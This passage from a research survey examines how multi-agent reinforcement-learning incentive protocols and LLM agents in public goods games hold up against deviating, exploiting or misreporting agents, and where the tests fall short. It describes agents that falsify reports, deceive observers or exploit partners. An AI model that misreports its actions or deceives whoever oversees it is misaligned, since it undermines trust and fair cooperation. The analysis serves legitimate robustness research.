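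People had to design these contracts by hand for each game. In Harvest, for example, an agent paid the others up to 10 for taking an apple with fewer than 4 other apples nearby. The designer has to know in advance which behaviour causes the problem.

More importantly for security, the simulation changes the agents' rewards directly once they have signed, so they cannot break a contract. The experiments therefore show what enforcement would achieve, but not how to provide it. In a real system, someone would have to observe the relevant actions, identify the agent responsible and collect the payment. Agents would not submit reports that they could falsify, but they could try to deceive whoever observes their actions.

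### Responding to each agent separately

An agent can also respond to its neighbours one by one, without adding up their messages or relying on an enforcer. *Reciprocal Reward Influence Encourages Cooperation From Self-Interested Agents* (Zhou, Hong and Kao, 2024) describes the Reciprocators that Li and colleagues later attacked with their controller. Reciprocators use ordinary actions in the game, not payments, to reward agents that help them and punish those that harm them.

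A Reciprocator measures influence by comparing what happened with what it would normally expect. If its partner usually cooperates half the time, a cooperative move raises the Reciprocator's expected reward in the running example by 1, and a defection lowers it by 1. For each other agent, it keeps a running balance:

new balance = old balance + their influence on it − its influence on them.

It then adds a bonus to its own reward, equal to the old balance multiplied by its current influence on that agent.

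Suppose both agents normally cooperate half the time and the balance starts at 0. In the first round, the partner defects and the Reciprocator cooperates, so the balance falls to −1 − 1 = −2. In the second round, the Reciprocator would lower the partner's reward by 1 if it defected, earning a bonus of (−2) × (−1) = 2, while cooperating would earn it −2. If the Reciprocator defects and the partner cooperates, the balance returns to −2 + 1 + 1 = 0. These figures include only each move's immediate effects.

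Zhou and colleagues tested this in the Prisoner's Dilemma, calculating the expected rewards exactly. The table compares how Reciprocators and naive learners perform against three kinds of partner. MFOS is a method that learns to steer its opponents over many repeated training runs.

| Partner | Reciprocator gets | Partner gets | Naive learner gets | Partner gets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Naive learner | −1.03 | −1.06 | −1.98 | −1.98 |
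| LOLA | −1.05 | −1.08 | −1.52 | −1.30 |
| MFOS | −1.06 | −0.98 | −1.88 | −0.65 |

MFOS still gained slightly more than the Reciprocator, but its lead was only 0.08, compared with 1.23 over the naive learner. In two-agent Coin, Reciprocators also taught naive learners to prefer their own coins.

The Reciprocator, like MATE, can fail to detect steady exploitation. It measures influence as a deviation from a baseline of normal behaviour, so a partner that always defects eventually has an influence of zero. Learning the baseline from many past episodes slows this process and makes the baseline harder to manipulate. But the reverse happened in tests where the agents learned from sampled games. Once a naive partner had become predictably cooperative, the Reciprocator's bonus faded and it began to exploit the partner. It returned to cooperation after the partner started defecting more often, and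 the cycle repeated.

Reciprocators don't exchange replies, so a liar has none to falsify. They also keep a separate balance for each other agent, which should stop one hostile neighbour from changing how they treat the rest. The minimum rule in MATE and DRIVE cannot do this. Both advantages require a Reciprocator to see every agent's actions and rewards, information that many protocols try to do without. If it had to rely on reported rewards, a misreporter could make helpful actions look harmful.

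Zhou and colleagues tested only pairs, in which any response reaches the right agent. In a group, an agent also needs a way to target its response. In Harvest, it could freeze a particular neighbour, but taking extra apples would punish everyone nearby. In four-agent Coin, an agent cannot tell the other colours apart, so if it retaliates by taking a coin, it is more likely to hurt a bystander than the thief.

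## How robustness is tested and what the tests leave out

Testing Reciprocators only in pairs is one design choice that affects what a robustness test can show. Others are how many agents misbehave, how those agents choose their actions, whether they are present from the start, and whether the other agents can still learn.

### Choosing the deviators

*Robust Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning by Mutual Information Regularization* (2023) formalizes the first choice. It labels each agent as a defender or an adversary, so a group of N agents has 2^N − 1 possible line-ups with at least one adversary. A group of 4 has 15 such line-ups, and a group of 12 has 4,095. If the agents are interchangeable, as in Coin, only the number of adversaries matters, so three tests, with one, two or three adversaries, cover every four-agent group that has both defenders and adversaries.

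Tests of incentive-sharing protocols have mostly stopped at one deviator, which can make a protocol look stronger than it is. Take the Complete deviator from the MATE tests, which sends no requests and no replies. With tokens of 1 and value estimates of zero, an honest agent in four-agent Coin learns from these average rewards when it finds someone else's coin (calculated from the published rule, assuming that nobody else takes the coin if it leaves it):

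| Complete deviators among the other three | Takes the coin | Leaves the coin |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 2 |
| 1 | 1.67 | 2 |
| 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 3 | 1 | 0 |

One deviator weakens the honest agent's reason to leave the coin, and a second removes it. Phan and colleagues tested with only one deviator.

They also decided in advance which steps their deviator would skip, so it learned only how to act in the game. A stronger test would train an adversary to find the most harmful combination of actions and messages. The 2023 preprint describes a version of this test for teams that have finished learning, in which the tester freezes the defenders and trains the adversary to minimise their reward. Frozen agents behave like a fixed part of the environment, so this is an ordinary reinforcement-learning problem, and a worst possible attack always exists. Training may not find that attack, so a team that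 survives a learned adversary may still be vulnerable to a better one.

In the preprint's tasks all agents share one reward, so the adversary's goal is to lower it. In a social dilemma, a thorough test would train one adversary to maximise its own reward and another to minimise everyone else's, because the two may behave quite differently. In Escape Room, for example, the first would leave through the door if it could, while the second might stand still for the whole episode.

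### Before, during or after training

In MATE and DRIVE, messages change only the reward an agent learns from. Altmann and colleagues state that a DRIVE agent's policy receives no messages as input. False reports and constant objections therefore have no effect once learning stops. A test on frozen agents would show perfect resistance to lying, but only because the agents no longer use the messages.

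Frozen agents can still lose to a partner's actions, and their memory affects whether they do. Altmann and colleagues tried histories of 1, 5 and 10 steps and chose 1, because longer ones made no significant difference. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, one step is enough to see that the partner has just defected. In Coin, an agent with one step of memory sees the current grid but not who took earlier coins, so after training it cannot retaliate against a partner that took its coins. The comparison of history lengths included no newcomer that exploited the agents, so it could not reveal this weakness.

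A third option is to add the deviator once the group cooperates and let everyone keep learning. MATE might do better in this test than in one where the deviator is present from the start. In the running example, a victim used to cooperation expects −1 per round, so if it gets −3 plus a token of 1, it falls short by 1. A victim that has seen only random play expects −1.5 and falls short by 0.5, so a smaller error in its value estimate could make it accept instead of object. These figures are calculated from the published rule. Running all three tests would show how well a protocol builds cooperation and, separately, how well it protects it.

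### What the measures can hide

Phan and colleagues use five measures, including efficiency (the sum of all environment rewards) and the own-coin rate. R_i is agent i's total environment reward in an episode, excluding tokens.

- Equality is 1 − Σ_i Σ_j |R_i − R_j| / (2N Σ_i R_i), which equals 1 when everyone earns the same.
- Sustainability is the average time step at which agents receive a positive environment reward. In Harvest, an agent that collects steadily for 250 steps scores about 125, while one that collects only in the first 50 scores about 25.
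- Peace is the average number of agents that are not frozen.

In Coin, efficiency and the own-coin rate overlap. A matching coin adds 1 to the total reward and a mismatched coin subtracts 1, so if the agents collect C coins at an own-coin rate of q,

efficiency = C(2q − 1).

Neither measure depends on which agent took whose coins. The following table shows the consequences, using rewards per step in two-agent games. The Harvest rewards are measurements from Altmann and colleagues, and the rest is calculated from the rules and the formulas above:

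| Game | Outcome | Agent 1 | Agent 2 | Efficiency | Equality |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Coin | Each takes only its own coins | 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 | 1 |
| Coin | Agent 1 also takes half of agent 2's | 0.75 | −0.25 | 0.5 | 0 |
| Coin | Each takes a quarter of the other's | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.5 | 1 |
| Harvest | Both show restraint | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.6 | 1 |
| Harvest | Agent 1 freezes agent 2 and harvests alone | 0.9 | −0.01 | 0.89 | 0.49 |
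| Harvest | Both harvest greedily | 0.06 | 0.06 | 0.12 | 1 |

The second and third rows have the same efficiency and the same own-coin rate of 0.75, although in one pair an agent exploits its partner and in the other both agents treat each other equally badly. In Harvest, efficiency is highest when one agent exploits the other.

Equality separates these cases, but it gives mutual defection a perfect score of 1. The formula also breaks down when total reward is negative. In the Prisoner's Dilemma, a defector with a reward of 0 and a victim with −3 would have an equality of 1.5, higher than the 1 scored by two agents that share everything equally. The measure is therefore reliable only in games like Harvest, where total rewards are normally positive.

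In larger groups, one agent's gain at the others' expense can also have little effect on group-wide measures. Suppose 12 agents earn 100 each, and one then finds a way to take 20 from each of the others. It ends up with 320, four times the 80 that each of the others has left. Efficiency, measured as total earnings, remains 1,200, and equality falls only from 1 to 0.82.

Peace can be similarly insensitive. Each hit freezes an agent for 25 of 250 steps, so an attacker needs ten well-timed hits to keep one agent frozen for a whole episode. In a group of 12, that lowers peace only from 12 to 11. A peaceful group also doesn't necessarily cooperate. In Phan and colleagues' 12-agent Harvest, the version of MATE that compares rewards with the episode average was the most peaceful method, but it was the least efficient and least sustainable of the learning methods and distributed rewards less equally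 than random play.

For the Prisoner's Dilemma, Altmann and colleagues instead report the share of rounds in which both agents cooperate. This share is zero when both agents defect in every round, and also when one agent exploits the other in every round.

A test in which an agent is made to deviate from the protocol needs to report results separately for that agent and for the honest agents, including the worst-off among them. Comparing these results with those from a group where the same agent complies shows how much it gains by deviating and how much the others lose. The test also needs a comparison with a group of naive learners, to show whether the protocol still helps when an agent deviates.

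### What each protocol has faced

This table brings together the main tests of the protocols, with the number of agents in brackets:

| Protocol | Deviations tested | Worlds | Strongest adversary | Argued or proposed, but never run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gifting | None planted, though agents could stop giving | Harvest (10) | Selfish learner | Identifying agents that accept gifts and give none |
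| LIO | Ignored payments, inactivity, reversed rewards, constant payments, lost messages | Escape Room (2, 4), Prisoner's Dilemma (2), Stag Hunt (2–4), Coin (4), Harvest (12) | Controller that adjusts payments and actions | Paying others for behaviour that harms them |
| MATE | Skipped steps, lost messages, unequal tokens | Coin (2, 4), Harvest (12) | Selfish learner that escapes objections | That limits on the shaped reward reduce exploitation |
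| *MEDIATE* | None | Coin (2, 6), Harvest | None | Evaluation with adversaries |
| DRIVE | None, only changing rewards | Prisoner's Dilemma (2), Coin (2, 4), Harvest (12) | None | Withheld messages, false replies, several adversaries at once |

The most capable adversary, the controller in the 2026 version of *PIMbot*, attacked LIO, whose agents cannot penalise anyone. MATE and DRIVE agents can penalise others, which gives an adversary another means of attack, but no test in the table includes an agent that sends false objections or false rewards. No test includes more than one deviator at a time either, so the table contains no evidence about deviators that work together.

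The gap is widest for DRIVE. Altmann and colleagues predict that its incentives will weaken gradually as fewer agents comply, and they say the critical level of compliance is "often close to a simple majority in practice". But every agent complied in all of their experiments, so neither claim was tested. The code for DRIVE is public, so a small change would be enough to repeat the Coin and Harvest experiments with zero, one, two and three agents that always send the same negative reply.

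### A large study of teams with a shared reward

Research on cooperative teams, whose members all receive the same reward, has varied its tests much more. *Empirical Study on Robustness and Resilience in Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning* (Li, Mao and colleagues, 2025) used 18 simulated tasks in which agents control robot hands, drone swarms, traffic signals or the voltage in a power grid. The simulations use models of real robots or data from real networks. The agents learned with one of three common algorithms (MADDPG, MAPPO or HAPPO).

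The researchers started from default settings and varied one of 15 hyperparameters at a time (settings the designer chooses, such as the learning rate). They trained the resulting 34 variants with 5 random seeds on every task. They then froze the policies and tested them under 27 conditions: one without any disturbance, 13 with a disturbance, and 13 that measured recovery afterwards. The total is 5 × 18 × 34 × 27 = 82,620 experiments, which took about 230,000 hours on graphics processors. Most of these experiments were evaluations, since the formula implies 3,060 trained teams, each tested 27 times.

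Of the 13 disturbances, six corrupted what agents observed, six corrupted their actions, and one changed physical properties of the environment, such as mass. The first two kinds ranged from random noise to attacks that an adversary had learned, and affected either one agent or all of them.

Li, Mao and colleagues distinguish robustness from resilience, and a team can do well on one but badly on the other. Robustness is the reward a team earns while a disturbance continues. Resilience is the reward the team earns in a new episode that starts from the state the disturbance left it in, with the disturbance removed.

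Teams that cooperated well under normal conditions also tended to withstand mild disturbances, but this link weakened as the disturbances grew. Teams that withstood corrupted actions did not necessarily withstand corrupted observations, and teams that coped with small errors in every agent could fail when one agent had large errors. MADDPG handled corrupted actions better, while the other two algorithms handled corrupted observations better.

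Hyperparameters had a stronger effect than the choice of algorithm in 9 of the 18 tasks. Three changes generally helped:

- keeping the best version of a team from training instead of the last one
- giving the value estimate a higher learning rate than the policy
- using Leaky ReLU, a function inside the neural network that keeps passing on a small signal for negative inputs

Some popular techniques lowered performance, including GAE and PopArt, which estimate or rescale returns. Using one network for all agents also lowered performance on average, though it helped when the agents were alike.

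With the best settings for each task, cooperation improved by an average of 53%, robustness by 35% and resilience by 60%. These figures are probably somewhat optimistic, because the researchers chose the settings by their scores on the same three measures. Part of the benefit of keeping the best version comes from the same kind of selection. The settings also improved the robustness of ERNIE, a separate method for training robust teams, by 66%. This is more convincing evidence, although the test used the same kinds of environment.

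### Why the results carry over only in part

An incentive-sharing protocol that tolerates lost messages may not tolerate false ones, and the result of a comparison between protocols may depend on the settings used. Altmann and colleagues chose their settings with a coarse search in the Prisoner's Dilemma and two-agent Coin, using unchanged rewards, and kept nearly all of them for the other experiments.

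Specific recommendations are less likely to carry over, because a setting that made cooperative teams more robust could weaken MATE's defence. In MATE, the value estimate also determines when an agent objects, and a higher learning rate would make a victim's estimate adjust to exploitation sooner. In the earlier example, the margin by which the victim objected took 20 updates to fall to 0.12. At double the learning rate, it would fall to 0.11 after 10 (calculated from the published rule).

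The agents in the 2025 study also had no reason to defect, because they shared one reward. They sent no payments that an adversary could falsify, and they did not learn during the tests. The attacks on a single agent's actions were fairly mild, because the adversarial policy had a weight of only 0.2 and the agent's normal policy had 0.8. The deviators in the MATE tests never followed the full protocol.

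The best response to a failing teammate is often the wrong response to an exploiter. If one robot in a team stops working, the others should carry on and make up for it. But in the Prisoner's Dilemma, an agent that keeps cooperating with a defector earns −3 per round. Continued cooperation would still score as more robust on efficiency, because the pair's total is −3, compared with −4 if both defected.

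The defence proposed in the 2023 preprint shows the same conflict. The method, called MIR3, trains a team without any adversary but adds a penalty to the reward:

reward − λ × I(history; actions).

MIR3 discourages agents from overreacting to a faulty teammate by penalizing mutual information, I, which measures how strongly an agent's actions depend on what it has seen. λ sets the size of the penalty. In a trial with real robots, MIR3 outperformed the best alternative by 14%.

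In a social dilemma, however, cooperation may depend on such reactions. Tit-for-tat copies its partner's last move. If the partner cooperates at random half the time, each tit-for-tat action carries 1 bit of information about that move, while the actions of an agent that always defects carry none. MIR3 would therefore penalise tit-for-tat but not the defector (calculated from the definition). Under Wolfe and Plotkin's condition, too, cooperation in the running example is worthwhile only if a partner reacts strongly to the previous round.

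### Partners the agents have never met

Agents that have trained together may cooperate only because they have adapted to each other's habits. Du and colleagues describe cooperation with new partners as a separate challenge. An agent must cooperate with strangers who reciprocate, resist those who try to exploit it, and adapt to unfamiliar conventions. One approach is to train the agent with several types of partner, so that it can identify a stranger's type from its actions and choose a suitable policy. This works only if the training partners were varied enough.

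Melting Pot, which Leibo and colleagues introduced in 2021, is a set of games for testing agents with unfamiliar partners. The designers train a separate background population and keep it hidden from the agents under test until those agents finish training. The tested agents then join members of that population in a game. Their score is their own average reward and excludes the background agents' rewards, so it rises when they exploit a stranger and falls when they are exploited.

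None of the evaluations in the protocol table uses Melting Pot, and the original work on Gifting and LIO came before it. So it remains unknown how agents trained with these protocols would perform among agents they haven't trained with.

The standard test would also miss much of what makes the protocols different, because no agent learns during it. A LIO agent could pay a background agent, but the payment would not change the recipient's policy. MATE and DRIVE agents would act on the policies they had already learned and gain nothing from exchanging messages. The test would still usefully show whether training with a protocol produces agents that can handle strangers. In four-agent Coin, they would probably do badly, because frozen agents without a memory of past thefts could do nothing about a newcomer that takes their coins.

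A test of the protocols themselves would need both sides to keep learning. It would also need a background population with several types of protocol behaviour, such as an agent that complies, one that defects silently, and one that objects to everything. The tested agents should not have met any of these agents in training.

### Language models that pay and punish

Researchers have also let language models reward and punish each other, usually in a public goods game. Each player receives some money and decides how much to put into a common pot. The game multiplies the pot and divides it equally, so the group does best if everyone contributes, but each player does best by keeping its money.

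Guzman Piedrahita, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Corrupted by Reasoning*, ran this game with groups of seven agents for 15 rounds. In each round, every agent chose between a group with sanctions and one without, received 20 tokens, and decided how many to contribute. Contributions were multiplied by 1.6. Agents in the sanctioning group then received another 20 tokens, each of which they could spend to add 1 to another agent's payoff or subtract 3 from it. The prompts did not give the agents a goal or tell them to cooperate.

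A reward in this game is budget-balanced because it moves one token from one agent to another, but a punishment destroys four tokens, one spent by the punisher and three taken from the target. Punishment can be a strong deterrent if agents share the cost. When all seven agents are in the same group, an agent that contributes nothing keeps about 15.4 more tokens than if it had contributed all 20, but it loses 18 if each of the other six spends one token punishing it (calculated from the rules).

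The models behaved very differently. The human figures come from an earlier experiment with a similar design:

| Players | Average contribution (of 20) | Choices with a contribution of 5 or less | Punishments per reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| Humans | 18.3 | Near zero by the end | 1.66 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 18.7 | 0% | 0.06 |
| GPT-4o | 13.7 | 0% | 0.00 |
| o3-mini, medium setting | 11.1 | 0% | 0.71 |
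| o1-preview | 9.2 | 51% | 0.08 |
| o1-mini | 5.4 | 69% | 0.60 |

Guzman Piedrahita and colleagues conclude that reasoning models, which are trained to work through a problem before answering, cooperate less than conventional ones. The averages support this, but they come from few runs, five for most models and only one for o1-preview and one version of o3-mini. The medium version of o3-mini is a reasoning model, yet it never contributed 5 tokens or fewer and always chose the sanctioning group. The experiments ran from January to March 2025, so they provide little evidence about the newest models.

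Llama-3.3-70B contributed the most but earned 46.8 tokens per round, less than GPT-4o's 48.1. If all agents had joined the same group and there had been no punishment, Llama's contributions should have earned it about 51. A little over one punishment token per agent per round would account for the shortfall from 51, but the published averages do not show whether punishment caused it.

Smaller models may punish the wrong players. *LLM Agents as Static Level-k Players in Behavioural Games* (2026) added a punishment stage to a public goods game and found that it did not increase cooperation at any model size. Agents that contributed more received more punishment, with a slope of 0.62 for models with 1.5 billion parameters, 0.54 for 7 billion and 0.41 for 14 billion. The punishment an agent received in one round had almost no link to the punishment it gave in the next. The models answered in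 free text, which a program converted into numbers, so misread answers could explain some of the pattern. If the pattern is real, these agents would do some of the same damage as a hostile misreporter without intending harm.

The agents in *Corrupted by Reasoning* respond to prompts that include the previous five rounds. Their parameters never change, so they do not learn in the sense used for LIO, MATE or DRIVE. A punishment can influence an agent's next answer, but it disappears from the prompt after five rounds.

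The main experiments also contain no planted defector. There appears to be little evidence from language-model games that combine sanctions with a deliberate cheat, although this design would make such a test easy. One scripted agent could join the sanctioning group and contribute nothing while the other six contributed everything. Before sanctions, it would earn 47.4 tokens and each of the others 27.4. The group's total would fall by only 5%, from 224 to 212 (calculated from the rules), so the test would again need separate figures for the defector and the rest.

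The names agents see for each other change every round, so the others could punish a defector immediately but could not track it from one round to the next. Testing a liar would require a larger change to the game, because the simulation shows every agent's true contribution. Agents would have to report their own contributions, and the others would have to use those reports to decide whom to reward or punish.
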